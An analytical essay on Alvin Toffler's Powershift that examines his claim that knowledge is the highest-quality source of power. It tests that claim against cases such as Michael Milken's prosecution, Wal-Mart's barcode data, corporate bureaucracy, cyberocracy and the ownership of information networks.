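# Alvin Toffler's Powershift (1990): knowledge, information technology and power

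## The book and its theory of power

*Powershift: Knowledge, Wealth, and Violence at the Edge of the 21st Century* (1990) is a book about power by the American journalist and futurist Alvin Toffler (1928–2016). Toffler holds that people get others to do what they want mainly through violence, wealth and knowledge. He argues that knowledge has become the most important of the three because violence and wealth now depend on it, and that companies and governments will therefore fight over who controls it.

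The book is the last of a trilogy. *Future Shock* (1970) dealt with the speed of change and the disorientation it causes, and *The Third Wave* (1980) with the direction of change. *Powershift* deals with who will control the changes still to come. Toffler's wife, Heidi, shared the work. Her name is not on the cover, but *Futurist Takes Stock of the Present*, a Los Angeles Times article published when the book came out, noted that Toffler describes a partnership in research and ideas in the preface.

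Critics disagreed about *Powershift*. In October 1995, an essayist in *The New Republic* thought it the weakest book in Toffler's trilogy and could not find "a single clear argument" about knowledge or power. In *Executive Book Report*, Castagna, a US Marine lieutenant who wanted every Marine officer to read the book, quotes an unnamed writer's verdict: "infuriatingly facile, shamefully simplistic and more or less right."

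### Three waves, and the upheavals of 1989–90

*Powershift* takes its historical scheme from its predecessor, *The Third Wave*, which treats history as a series of waves, each a new way of producing and living that spreads across the world at its own speed. The First Wave, agriculture, began around 8000 BC and was unchallenged until some time between 1650 and 1750, when the Second Wave, industry, began. Toffler dates the start of the Third Wave, the information-based society, in the United States to the decade from about 1955, when white-collar and service workers first outnumbered blue-collar workers and computers came into wide use. Waves overlap, so one country can undergo two or three at once, and Toffler traces much political conflict to their collisions. He admits that the scheme is crude and that one could divide the past into "12 or 38 or 157 pieces" instead.

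The scheme owes a good deal to Marx. The Tofflers spent five years in the 1950s organizing workers in Ohio factories, and although they gave up on socialism, they continued to explain societies by how they produce things. In *Powershift*, the characteristic source of power is violence in the First Wave, wealth in the Second, and knowledge in the Third.

Toffler begins with institutions that were losing power. The Soviet empire in Eastern Europe had collapsed in 1989. General Motors had been the model manufacturer twenty years earlier, but now one of its senior officials said, "We are running for our lives." IBM, which once had almost no competition, faced NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu in Japan, Bull in France and ICL in Britain. Patients who used to defer to doctors now talked back and sued. Even in Japan, where the economy was booming, the ruling party, the trade ministry and the main business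 federation had weakened.

Toffler says that a powershift "does not merely transfer power. It transforms it." Several of his examples show only a transfer. When Fujitsu takes customers from IBM, one computer maker gains what another loses, and the kind of power stays the same. The doctors are a better example. According to *Powershift*, a hostile review by Plank (1991), Toffler argues that the profession had lost its monopoly of knowledge because anyone could buy the 2,354-page *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a handbook of drugs, or search the medical literature from a home computer. Plank replies that the handbook is mostly unintelligible to readers without training in pharmacology, and that families in the rural Ozarks already owned "doctor books" fifty years earlier. Toffler's own first chapter supports Plank's objection. Patients gained a voice, but the chapter lists insurance companies,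 managed care groups and government as the bodies that now control American health care, and their power comes from money and legal authority.

### What Toffler means by power

Toffler's working definition of power, as quoted in Spinuzzi's blog summary of the book, is the use of violence, wealth and knowledge "to make people perform in a given way." The definition covers only purposeful power over people, so it excludes accidental influence and mastery of nature.

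Knowledge has a very wide meaning in this definition. In a passage that The Marginalian's *Powershift* reprints, Toffler includes data, information and theories, but also unspoken assumptions, values, imagination and intuition. None of it has to be true. Jarche, in *power shifts*, quotes Toffler's warning that the data may be incorrect and the knowledge unwise. A successful lie and a sermon therefore both count as uses of knowledge. Because almost every human act involves some belief or value, it is hard to think of a case of power in which knowledge, defined this broadly, played no part, and a claim that no case could contradict explains little. Plank complains of a lack of precise definitions, and the complaint is fair for the word "knowledge".

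Toffler laid out his theory in an appendix of 25 assumptions, which a blogger typed out in Wirearchy's *Alvin Toffler’s “PowerShift” … 25 Core Assumptions*. The first five describe power as a system. Power is part of every human relationship and is in itself neither good nor bad (1). Nobody is free of it, but one person's loss is not always another's gain (2). Small systems of power nest inside larger ones, with feedback between them (3), so the same person can be powerful at home and weak at work (4). Because relationships keep changing, power does too (5). The second assumption is important because if power were a fixed quantity, it could only be transferred from one person to another.

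The next three contain the argument. People have needs and desires, so anyone who can satisfy them, or refuse to, has potential power (6). Castagna reports that Toffler calls power the "reciprocal of desire." Needs and the tools for meeting or denying them vary enormously, but the primary tools are violence, wealth and knowledge, and most other resources derive from these (7). Toffler calls these three the power triad. They differ in quality, and knowledge ranks highest (8).

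### Why knowledge ranks highest

Toffler uses "quality" to mean versatility, the range of things a person can do with a source of power. His ranking of the sources depends on a premise about each one.

Violence is the low-quality source of power in Toffler's theory because people use it chiefly to punish. Castagna adds another reason from the book, that victims often seek revenge. Toffler writes "chiefly" in the appendix, but Castagna's summary changes this to "only," which is too strong. A gang that sells protection also offers its customers a reward of sorts, and a jailer can hold prisoners in place whatever they want.

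Wealth is a medium-quality source of power. Its owner can use it to reward as well as punish, by paying a bonus or withholding wages, and can convert it into many other resources, but money runs out.

Someone with knowledge can also punish and reward, and can persuade people that an action is in their own interest, so that neither a threat nor a payment is needed. Knowledge also helps its holder prevent challenges that would otherwise call for violence or money. Toffler also calls it the most democratic source of power, partly because it does not run out with use. That premise holds better for learning than for power, since a blackmailer's secret or a stock trader's tip is worth nothing once everybody has it.

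Suppose a company's managers want a rival to leave a regional market where it earns $4 million a year. They could hire someone to burn down the rival's warehouse, but the rival would claim on its insurance, call the police and come back angrier. They could use money, either by selling below cost until the rival gives up, which hurts both firms, or by buying the rival's regional business for, say, $40 million. The purchase would probably work, but the company would have spent the $40 million, and another firm may enter the market hoping for a similar offer. Or they could show the rival, with sound figures, that the same staff and trucks would earn $6 million a year in the neighboring region. The rival would then leave voluntarily, earn $2 million more a year and have no reason to retaliate.

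Persuasion is by far the cheapest of these, so it is easy to see why Toffler puts it first. But if the neighboring region is really worth only $3 million, honest figures give the rival a reason to stay. The managers must then either lie, which works only until the rival checks, or go back to money or fire. Knowledge is the most versatile source of power, but whether its best use is available depends on the facts of the case.

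### An ingredient of force and wealth

Short accounts of the book tend to say that knowledge replaces violence and wealth as a source of power. The Publishers Weekly review of *Powershift* (1990) summarizes the thesis as "Knowledge, not violence nor money, is the essence of power." Castagna describes knowledge as "replacing the more traditional forms of power," and Jarche describes a shift from force and wealth to knowledge.

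In a chapter 2 passage quoted by The Marginalian, Toffler writes that knowledge was once "an adjunct of money power and muscle power" but has become "their very essence," the "most important ingredient of force and wealth." Force and wealth therefore remain sources of power. Spinuzzi describes the sources as layers, with wealth and knowledge added on top of violence, which never fell out of use. Toffler is partly to blame for the confusion over whether knowledge replaces the other two, since he titled one chapter "The Ultimate Substitute" and argued separately that knowledge can stand in for labor, energy and capital in production.

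The laser-guided bombs of the 1991 Gulf War are a fair example, since they needed guidance to hit their targets but still killed with explosives.

Toffler claims both that knowledge outranks the other sources of power and that it is their main ingredient. If the first claim is right, people who have knowledge should gain on generals and bankers. If the second is right, generals and bankers who can buy knowledge may become stronger still, since the engineer who designs a guidance system, for example, does not choose the target. Steinmayer (1991), in *The future as we will suffer it*, a furious review for the Malaysian newspaper *New Straits Times*, expected the second outcome, arguing that elites will monopolize money, knowledge and violence together, as they have for 7,000 years. The second claim is more plausible, and it does not imply that power moves toward the people who know things.

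### Michael Milken and the limits of versatility

Michael Milken, a financier whom Toffler admired, is a hard case for the ranking. He ran the junk-bond business of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert in the 1980s. Junk bonds are high-interest debts of companies that lenders consider risky. Toffler (1990) named Milken and the banker J. P. Morgan in the title of *Powershift*'s chapter on wealth. According to Publishers Weekly, Toffler credits Milken with making finance more competitive and less monopolistic. Steinmayer likewise found that the book portrays Milken as a pioneer who widened access to capital.

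This is partly true. Milken's bonds did create a new source of money for smaller companies, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sobbing Milken Pleads Guilty to Six Felonies* (1990) acknowledged, though they also gave corporate raiders huge amounts of instant cash. But the market soon belonged to Milken, whom a Columbia Business School case summary describes as "creating and then controlling" it. His advantage came largely from knowing which risky companies would repay their debts and which investors would lend to them, and it earned him $550 million in 1987 alone.

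Prosecutors brought a 98-count indictment against Milken in 1989. In April 1990 he pleaded guilty to six felonies, including conspiracy and mail fraud, agreed to pay $600 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. That November, a month after *Powershift* came out, Judge Kimba Wood sentenced him to ten years in prison for "general deterrence," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Milken Gets 10 Years*. He served about two years. In Toffler's terms, Milken had abundant knowledge, the highest-quality source of power, and a billion dollars of wealth, the medium-quality source, but he lost to force, the lowest-quality source.

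Toffler's eighth assumption concerns the versatility of a source of power, meaning how many things its holder can do with it. Versatility differs from strength, which is the holder's ability to prevail when someone with another source resists. Readers who take "highest quality" to mean "wins" are adding their own claim about strength, although the phrase is easy to read that way.

Toffler could reasonably reply that the government won through knowledge, as his claim that knowledge is the main ingredient of force would suggest, but force still settled the matter. The case grew out of the testimony of Ivan Boesky, a speculator whom prosecutors had already caught. Several of the crimes were attempts to control information. In one, Milken used Boesky's company to help a client sell a large block of shares without the public finding out. He lost when the government learned what he had hidden,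 and his plea agreement obliged him to tell investigators everything he knew about Drexel's dealings. But a journalist with the same files could only have embarrassed Milken, while the government could lock him up. Boesky was also facing prison, and Milken, according to the White House in 2020, pleaded guilty so that prosecutors would drop the charges against his younger brother.

The better reply is that Toffler never denied any of this. The essayist in The New Republic quotes *Powershift* as saying that nothing will soon "take the gun out of the hands of the state." On that reading, Toffler's ranking is advice about which form of power to try first, not a prediction of who will win a conflict. The ranking then survives the Milken case, but as a much less dramatic claim. President Trump's pardon of Milken in February 2020 also helps Toffler a little. The official statement said that Milken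 had "democratized corporate finance," which is close to Toffler's own judgment. Decades of philanthropy and advocacy had persuaded a president, though the pardon was again something that only the state could grant.

### Galbraith and Boulding

Two economists had published three-part schemes of power shortly before Toffler. John Kenneth Galbraith, in *The Anatomy of Power* (1983), distinguished condign power, which wins obedience by punishment or the threat of it, from compensatory power, which wins it by reward, and conditioned power, which works by changing what people believe. These are the same as Toffler's punishing, rewarding and persuading. But Galbraith separated these instruments from their sources, which he took to be personality, property and organization. Toffler combines the two, treating knowledge as both something a person has and a way of acting on others. Galbraith's version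 explains Milken's case better. The government had organization, in the form of investigators, courts and prisons, which a single rich and clever man lacked. Toffler's triad includes organization only among the resources that derive from its three main sources.

Kenneth Boulding, whom Toffler knew by the early 1960s, differs from him more deeply. In *Three Faces of Power* (1989) Boulding named threat, exchange and integrative power, which is the capacity to create loyalty, respect, affection and a sense of legitimacy. He thought integrative power the most important, because threats and trade achieve little without it. Loyalty is not knowledge in any ordinary sense, since soldiers can obey an order they know is foolish. Toffler could count loyalty as knowledge because his wide definition includes values, but the word then has to cover two quite different reasons for obeying. Legitimacy also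 mattered in the Manhattan courtroom. Milken, who was out on bail, came to the hearing on his own and told the judge that he had been wrong. He did so partly because of the guards, and partly because nearly everyone, himself included, accepted that a court had the right to judge him.

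## Whether knowledge replaces capital and spreads power

Toffler concludes from the growing importance of knowledge that it can replace labor, materials and capital in production, and that it spreads power because poor and weak people can acquire it. The first conclusion is economic and the second is political, and one can be true without the other. For example, a factory owner who replaces half the workforce with software has substituted knowledge for labor, but has probably gained power over the workers who remain.

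### The "ultimate substitute"

Toffler calls knowledge the "ultimate substitute," meaning that people who know more can produce the same thing with less of almost everything else. A tailor with a better cutting pattern gets more shirts from a roll of cloth. A shopkeeper with a good sales forecast keeps less stock, and so needs less storage space and a smaller loan. Educational Psychology Interactive's *Major Social Trends Described by Toffler and Toffler (1994)* quotes the Tofflers' claim that new technologies were also reducing the capital needed to make dishwashers, stoves and vacuum cleaners.

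Toffler calls the resulting economy "super-symbolic" because people in it make wealth mainly by handling data, ideas and symbols. According to Castagna, factories survive but make customized goods for small markets, and electronic pulses replace paper money, which is too slow. Toffler attributes the change to an upheaval in society's whole stock of knowledge, not to "computer hype or mere financial manipulation." *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994), a manifesto that Toffler co-wrote, later made a stronger claim, naming "the overthrow of matter" as the central event of the 20th century.

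Harris and Davidson (1994), two left-wing admirers of the Tofflers, collected evidence for the economic claim in *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Crisis of Capitalism*. They reported that by 1988 American industry needed only 40% of its blue-collar workforce to match its 1977 output, and that Japan produced two and a half times as much in 1985 as in 1965 without using more raw materials or energy.

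The claim is weakest for capital. Knowledge has made dishwashers cheaper to produce, but it has also made possible new products that need enormous investment. A factory for the most advanced computer chips costs around $20 billion, and the data centers that run AI are expensive too. A new company with expertise but little money can't build either, though it can write software.

### Lighter products and heavier economies

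A Polish critic later argued that most of Toffler's arguments were false. The critic said production was not "dematerializing," because developed countries' use of materials was slowly rising.

One side measured material use per dollar of output, while the other measured total use. Harris and Davidson report that weight per dollar of value fell by 43% between 1967 and 1988, but an economy that made that cut while doubling its output would still use 14% more material. Similarly, according to *The Information Revolution and Sustainability*, the average new American car went from 15.8 miles per gallon in 1975 to 27.8 in 1991, but Americans also drove much more, and the country burned slightly more gasoline in 1991 than in 1975.

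Worldwide, the critic has clearly been right. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, material extraction rose from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to about 106 billion now, or from 23 to 39 kilograms per person per day. The evidence for rich countries is disputed. Andrew McAfee, in *More from Less* (2019), found that American use of most metals, timber and fertilizer had passed its peak while the economy kept growing. But a country can also reduce its own use of steel by importing finished cars. Wiedmann and colleagues, in *The Material Footprint of Nations* (2015), found that much of the apparent saving in rich countries shrank or disappeared once they counted the materials that went into imports. Toffler was right about the typical product, but if he meant the whole economy, he was wrong. Steinmayer had a point in complaining that the book assumed growth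 without limits and never considered scarce resources.

A supplier's power depends less on the tonnage it ships than on whether buyers can find a substitute. Toffler and Toffler (1995), in *Creating a New Civilization*, wrote that countries ship huge amounts of bauxite, nickel and copper only because "we lack the knowledge to convert local materials into usable substitutes." That may be true in principle, but buyers can use only the substitutes they already know how to make. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. A car contains a few pounds of these at most, yet within weeks Ford had to stop production at a plant in Chicago. China's hold on the market comes from its skill in refining as well as from its mines, so the example partly supports Toffler's argument that knowledge is a source of power.

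### Why the factories did not come home

Toffler also predicted that work which companies had sent abroad for cheap labor would return, because speed would come to matter more than wages.

The reasoning is sound for some goods. Suppose a shirt costs $6 to make at home and $3 abroad, and sells for $20 while it is in fashion and $5 afterwards. The foreign shirts arrive eight weeks later. If a third of them miss the fashion, foreign shirts sell for $15 on average and make a profit of $12 each, compared with $14 for a domestic shirt, so it is more profitable to make the shirts at home. If only one foreign shirt in ten is late, the average profit on foreign shirts rises to $15.50, and it is more profitable to make them abroad.

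For most goods, the work stayed abroad. The United States had nearly 18 million manufacturing jobs in 1990 and fewer than 12 million in 2010, though automation accounts for part of the fall. Americans now import almost all their clothes. The need for speed brought some work closer to the United States, but not back to it. Around 2000, American retailers bought some of the clothes they needed to restock quickly from Mexico, even though factory wages there were about three times China's. Asian suppliers also became faster. A New York store could send a design across the world electronically, and the factories that responded within weeks won the order.

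Toffler's own theory explains the failure well. If knowledge can substitute for space and time, a factory's distance from its customers is much less of a disadvantage, and its low wages matter more. Some of the factories that have returned recently did so for other reasons. The US government awarded the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC up to $6.6 billion toward its plants in Arizona, mainly because it feared depending on Taiwan for chips.

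### Workers who are hard to replace

Toffler also expected power to spread because workers were becoming harder to replace. Newcomers could learn most industrial jobs quickly, so employers could treat workers as interchangeable, and workers had little bargaining power. In the super-symbolic economy, jobs need specialized skills that keep changing, and employees work in teams that take time to build trust, so replacing someone becomes slow and expensive. Toffler and Toffler call this the "non-interchangeability of labor."

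They also use it to explain unemployment. In an industrial economy with a million people out of work, a government could spend enough to create a million jobs, and almost any unemployed person could fill almost any of them. If the new jobs need particular skills, many will stay vacant, so the government should focus on spreading knowledge, not only money. This argument was too pessimistic about the old remedies. American unemployment fell from 7.5% in 1992 to 4% in 2000, which suggests that ordinary growth could still put most unemployed people back to work.

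Early evidence gave little sign that workers were gaining bargaining power. Harris and Davidson noted that temporary and other insecure jobs made up 60% of new jobs in 1993, and that men's median hourly wage fell by 2.7% that year while profits recovered. Computers were also replacing middle managers, whose work had been to pass information up and down the company.

Toffler's argument here has two gaps. First, a specialist who is hard to replace may also find it hard to move to another employer. Educational Psychology Interactive draws this lesson from the Tofflers' text, noting that a knowledge worker who has to change jobs cannot easily find another that pays well. The only engineer who can maintain a company's system can demand a raise if three rivals use the same system, but not if nobody else does. Second, an employer can sometimes write a skill into software and copy it, which makes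 the person who had the skill easier to replace.

### The most democratic source of power

Toffler argues that knowledge is the most democratic source of power because the weak and the poor can also acquire it, while force and wealth belong to the strong and the rich. Knowledge can spread power in this way only if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, and if poor people can get it, can use it, and still benefit from it once others have it.

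Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it does not reduce the amount available to others. If someone with $100 shares it equally with three neighbors, each of the four has $25. If a farmer has a formula that saves $100 a year on fertilizer and teaches it to three neighbors, each of the four saves $100 a year.

A trading secret, by contrast, stops giving its owner an edge once others know it. Suppose an investor has worked out that a $10 share will soon be worth $12. By quietly buying 1,000 shares, she can make $2,000. If she tells the whole market first, other investors immediately bid the price up to $12 and she makes nothing, even though she knows as much as before. Knowledge can therefore be non-rival in use but rival as an advantage. Power over other people often depends on that advantage, so owners of knowledge have a reason to keep it secret precisely because it is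 easy to share.

Toffler came close to admitting this. Dyson and colleagues quote the writer Peter Huber as saying that information "can be replicated at almost no cost," so everyone could in theory consume all of it. But a few paragraphs later they argue that new knowledge is typically customized and perishable (the right information at the right moment) and is "by nature a private good." Such knowledge can still be copied, but the copy is of little use to anyone else. If the most valuable knowledge has to be made to order, people with money will get more of it.

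Assumption 20 in the appendix to *Powershift* is even more awkward. In Wirearchy's transcription, Toffler writes that knowledge is "even more maldistributed than arms and wealth." He concludes that redistributing knowledge, and especially "knowledge about knowledge," is more important than redistributing arms or wealth, and can lead to their redistribution.

Toffler calls knowledge the most democratic source of power, yet in assumption 20 he calls it the most unequally distributed. The two claims are compatible if "democratic" describes what could happen and assumption 20 describes what has happened so far. A library can be open to everyone in a town where few people can read. But on this reading, Toffler is recommending a policy, not predicting that power will spread by itself. He also needs to explain why something so easy to share is distributed more unequally than guns. He has no way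 to measure that inequality, since knowledge in his wide sense has no unit like the dollar.

The last part of assumption 20 is easier to check. Almost nobody used the internet in 1990, and about six billion people do now. Over the same period, according to the Federal Reserve, the richest 1% of American households increased their share of the country's wealth from about 23% to about 31%. Taxes and share prices contributed a lot to that increase, and inequality might have grown even more without the internet. Still, the enormous spread of information did not bring a redistribution of wealth. Toffler's own consulting firm concedes this in *Technology has Exposed the Gap Between Wealth and Poverty*, which opens with his line about democratic power and then says that the gap is widening. The firm expects poor people to use the internet to discover how far behind they are and perhaps to organize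 a revolt.

### Plank's case that nothing had shifted

William Plank, who taught modern languages and literature at Eastern Montana College, thought that Toffler had confused access to information with the ability to use it. Besides his reply about the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, Plank argued that searching the medical literature required a computer and a modem, and that public education had declined so far that many Americans could not read the directions on an aspirin bottle. The claim about the aspirin bottle was an exaggeration, but a 1992 federal survey placed more than a fifth of American adults at the lowest of five literacy levels.

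Plank believed that the Reagan years had concentrated wealth, education and access to information in the same upper classes. He concluded that "there is no powershift," and that electronic information was a conservative force. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, in which computers kept the records of a welfare system that might otherwise have collapsed and forced people to find another answer to poverty. Customized goods did not impress Plank either, because Ford offered 25 models, up from five in 1949, but Americans depended just as much on the internal combustion engine.

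Plank also argued that none of this was new, since bankers had frustrated the feudal nobility in the 15th century and translations of the Bible "turned Europe upside down" in the 16th. But the translations weaken his case because they are a good example of what Toffler had in mind. The clergy lost much of their control over the Bible once ordinary people could read it or hear it in their own language, and a similar shift could happen again.

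Toffler could also reply that he never expected access to be enough or to come about by itself. He already grants in Assumption 20 that knowledge is very unequally distributed, and he wanted the United States to build the networks that would spread it. In a 1991 article excerpted by Elon University, he called these networks as critical to economic development as the railroads had once been. This answers Plank's point about modems but not Plank's point about training. UNU-WIDER's *weightless developing economy* makes the same distinction, arguing that "participation matters-not just access." Its example is 14th-century China, which it says had adequate scientific knowledge but suffered because the public and the governing elite knew too little about the benefits of science.

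Toffler's best reply is that a few patients can learn to read the handbook and act for the rest. AIDS activists in New York were doing this while he was finishing the book. Members of ACT UP taught themselves virology and the design of drug trials, published their own research agenda in 1989, and won places on the government committees that planned the trials. They helped persuade officials to give patients earlier access to experimental drugs. Mark Harrington, one of the leaders, had no scientific training, but he did have a Harvard degree. Officials also had another reason to listen, because more than a thousand protesters had besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration in October 1988.

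## Control of information in companies, networks and states

The AIDS activists gained influence by learning what the experts knew. In Toffler's main business example, shopkeepers gained influence in a similar way.

### The barcode

For most of the 20th century, a company like Procter & Gamble knew more about soap sales than the shops that sold it. The company received orders from the whole country and paid for market research, while a grocer knew little beyond what he had ordered and what was still on the shelf. If the company's salesman said that a new brand deserved more space, the grocer had no figures to dispute the claim. In *Powershift*, Toffler describes the manufacturer as standing between retailer and customer and controlling the information that reached both.

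Barcode scanners, which American supermarkets began using in 1974, recorded every item sold, its price and the time of sale. In *Wal-Mart & the Bar Code*, an article for the PBS program Frontline, Lewallen quotes a former Wal-Mart store manager who says the chain could track an item's sales by week, day and hour. Edna Bonacich, a sociologist, told the program that Wal-Mart's power shifted when it began to develop control over information technology.

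Suppose a store has room at eye level for one of two detergents. Each week, Brand A sells 100 boxes and earns the store 30 cents a box, or $30, while Brand B sells 60 boxes and earns 60 cents a box, or $36. Without a scanner, the store's manager notices that A is popular and gives it the space. Scanner data would show that B earns more, and the manager could then tell A's maker to cut its wholesale price by more than 6 cents a box or lose the spot. The maker knows its own national sales but not what the store earns on B.

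The figures are of little use to a store that can't carry out the threat. A corner shop with a scanner can do the same sum, but a detergent maker would hardly notice losing its business, whereas Wal-Mart accounts for around 15% of Procter & Gamble's sales. The trade magazine Progressive Grocer (2009) attributes the shift in power to loyalty card data and the consolidation of the industry. In *The U.S. Economy’s Power Shift*, the management writer Peter Drucker observed that Wal-Mart, rather than the manufacturer, now decided what to produce, how much to produce and when to deliver it. Ito-Yokado did the same in Japan for its 4,300 7-Eleven stores.

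Wal-Mart also shared much of its information, and its advantage came from deciding who could see which data. From 1991 it let suppliers see how their products were selling so that they could keep the shelves full, and it lost no power by doing so. But in 2001 it stopped sharing checkout data with the research firms whose market reports its rivals could buy.

Greater power did not necessarily bring grocers greater profits. Paul Messinger and Chakravarthi Narasimhan, in *Has Power Shifted in the Grocery Channel?* (1995), found little sign that American grocers as a group had gained profits at manufacturers' expense. Competition between supermarkets probably passed much of the benefit to shoppers as lower prices.

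A scanner records what sold, and a loyalty card identifies who bought it. If a slow-selling cheese is a favorite of the store's biggest spenders, dropping it may send them elsewhere for all their groceries. Toffler noticed early that customers were starting to give companies data as well as money, and he described retailers, manufacturers, banks and credit-card issuers fighting over that data. Shoppers got discounts but little say over how companies used the data. This is a problem for his theory, which calls knowledge the most democratic source of power.

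### Cubbyholes and channels

Toffler saw similar contests inside companies. He describes a bureaucracy as a way of grouping facts as well as people. Each department is a "cubbyhole" of specialized information, and its specialists have power because they control that information. Middle managers control the "channels" between departments. People in different departments seldom talk to each other, so the manager above them collects their reports, combines them and passes the result upward.

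If a company's washing machines keep breaking down, the repair staff may know which part fails, the buyers that they changed suppliers in March, and the accountants that the new part saves $2 a machine. Only a manager who hears from all three can work out that the company is saving $2 and spending $10 on repairs, and she can decide whether to tell her own boss.

Toffler argues that fast change overloads both the cubbyholes and the channels. A more varied economy requires more kinds of information, so cubbyholes multiply and their contents go out of date sooner. Departments are harder to move than computer files because people fight to protect their jobs and budgets. When a new problem belongs to no department, a company typically sets up a committee, whose junior members are mainly there to protect their own departments. If that fails, the chief executive appoints a "czar," who has to get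 his information from the same departments, and then a personal troubleshooter, whom the departments sabotage. Meanwhile, messages clog the channels, and managers begin to pass information outside them.

Toffler's example of a problem without a cubbyhole is the arrival of small foreign cars in the United States in the late 1950s, which he says Detroit ignored because no unit was responsible for fighting foreign competition. This is unfair, because all three big carmakers brought out compact cars for the 1960 model year, and imports fell from about 10% of the American market in 1959 to about 5% in 1962. Departments and managers had not kept the companies from noticing the competition, though the companies did much worse against the Japanese later.

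Toffler's account of Japan is more persuasive. Employees who joined a large Japanese firm in the same year kept in touch as they rose through different departments, and told one another over beer and sake what was really going on. This network, the *dokikai*, made the bureaucracy work better by bypassing its formal channels. Toffler thought that even the *dokikai* was breaking down. He blamed the assumption, common to all bureaucracies, that a company can specify in advance who needs to know what.

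Toffler expected "flex-firms," which can combine several kinds of organization, to replace many bureaucracies. One kind expands and shrinks on a schedule, as the US Census Bureau does. Another is the "skunkworks," a team that gets a loosely defined problem and some money and works outside the company's normal rules. He also expected some teams to form without permission and large firms to depend more on small, flexible suppliers. He did not expect bureaucracy to disappear, and he warned that people were already treating "networks" as a cure for everything.

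### Who inherits the middle manager's power?

If a computer can combine the three departments' reports, the company no longer needs the manager to do it. The power she had from controlling this information could pass to the repair staff, who can now see the accounts, or to the chief executive, who can now see the repair reports.

David Ronfeldt, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, wrote in *Cyberocracy Is Coming* (1992) that new information systems might let top managers run complex operations without relying heavily on middle managers. In some companies this would extend top managers' control, and in others it would help junior staff and outside investors challenge management.

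In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied more than 300 large American companies and found that they had lost layers of management and that more managers reported directly to the chief executive. Toffler would have expected this. But in *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), Wulf concluded that flattening had often moved more control and decision-making to the top. Removing a layer of managers lets a chief executive deal directly with the people below it and interfere more in their work.

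Ronfeldt found the same pattern in the White House. The communications equipment in its situation room first helped President Kennedy's staff take a fuller part in foreign policy. Later presidential aides, especially Henry Kissinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski, used it to keep the State and Defense Departments out. In Congress, computers helped ordinary members challenge committee chairs, who had relied on information from their own files and staffs. But members could also use the databases to get reelected, and the executive branch rarely let Congress use executive databases and simulation models.

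Ronfeldt's word "cyberocracy" means rule through information. Officials in a bureaucracy get power from their budgets, staff and place in the hierarchy. A "cybercrat" would get power from access to information and advisers inside or outside government. Ronfeldt was cautious about how soon this would happen, since federal agencies were struggling even to install computers. An official of Congress's auditing agency testified in 1989 that the government spent about $20 billion a year on information technology and management, but that he would struggle to name one development project that could serve as a model.

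Ronfeldt left open whether cyberocracy would be democratic, totalitarian or a mixture. In *The Prospects for Cyberocracy (Revisited)*, Ronfeldt and Varda (2008) still thought it was too early to describe cyberocracy precisely. A forecast that allows for all three outcomes is hard to prove wrong, but Ronfeldt was right not to assume that the spread of computers would weaken rulers.

### Info-wars

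Toffler calls a struggle for control of information an "info-war." According to Castagna, he thought that companies already collecting intelligence on their rivals would be tempted by "commercial covert action," that espionage would be one of the boom businesses of the coming decades, and that intelligence agencies might hire private firms.

This was one of Toffler's better forecasts. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies that included Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. The film producer Harvey Weinstein hired Black Cube, a firm run largely by former Israeli intelligence officers, to investigate his accusers and the journalists talking to them. When Russian troops advanced on Kyiv in 2022, newspaper readers could follow their convoy in photographs from a commercial satellite company.

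Toffler was less convincing about who would win. In a 1993 interview with *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, he said that the right byte in the right place could neutralize an enormous amount of military power, and told readers to think of "the very, very smart hacker sitting in Tehran." In the most famous attack of this kind, Iran was the target. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's control equipment and, by most accounts, copies of the centrifuges to practice on. The worm was easy to copy, but two well-funded states had to work out what to put in it. In the same interview, Toffler predicted that armed forces would combine training, precision weapons, espionage and propaganda into "knowledge strategies," which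 seems more feasible for a large state than for a lone hacker.

He also expected governments to lose control of information at home. In a passage that *Electronic Infrastructure Feature* reprints, he wrote that the new media would make it impossible for governments, or their revolutionary opponents, to manage ideas and information "as they once did." Ronfeldt quotes George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, as saying that communist governments would fall behind if they stifled the new technologies and risk their monopoly on information if they allowed them.

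China has so far escaped Shultz's dilemma. It has more than a billion internet users and an advanced technology industry, and the Communist Party still rules. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but deleted posts that might lead people to act together. Toffler's sentence is literally true, because the party no longer manages information as it did when it controlled every newspaper, but the party still manages it.

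### Highways or railroads

Toffler's call for a national digital network, which he compared to the railroads, appears in *Highways of the Mind or Toll Roads Between Information Castles?* (Karraker, 1991), an account of the dispute over who should own such a network. Senator Al Gore wanted the federal government to spend $400 million over five years on a fast network for researchers, much as it had paid for the interstate highways. IBM and MCI, a telephone company, proposed to build a private one and charge for its use.

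Karraker called the private plan the railroad model and recalled that towns the railroads ignored had withered. Railroad owners also had power over the farmers they served, since a farmer with only one line to market had to pay what its owner charged. Gore's public network had a similar problem, because it made no provision for schools or local libraries. Dave Hughes, a former army colonel who had helped connect one-room schoolhouses in Montana, wanted it to reach all 16,000 school districts. He feared that the highways would become "Super Toll Roads between Castles."

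The network largely followed the railroad model. In 1995 the government retired its main research network and left the traffic to commercial carriers. Federal subsidies later helped almost every American school get online, so Hughes's fear about access did not come true. Karraker's worry about censorship remains more relevant, because a private owner could refuse to carry unpopular speech that the First Amendment would protect on a government network.

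A network's owner gains still more power if the network processes messages as well as carrying them. Toffler called this capacity "extra-intelligence." For example, a network might convert one company's purchase order into a format that another company's computer can use. The network's computers have to read the order to convert it, so the owner can learn who is buying what from whom.

### Power at the hub

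The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye doubted that networks would make states more equal. In *Power and Interdependence in the Information Age* (1998), they argued that cheap communication spreads information that people are willing to give away, but that collecting new information, for example with spy satellites, remains expensive. They added that the first country to build a system often sets its standards.

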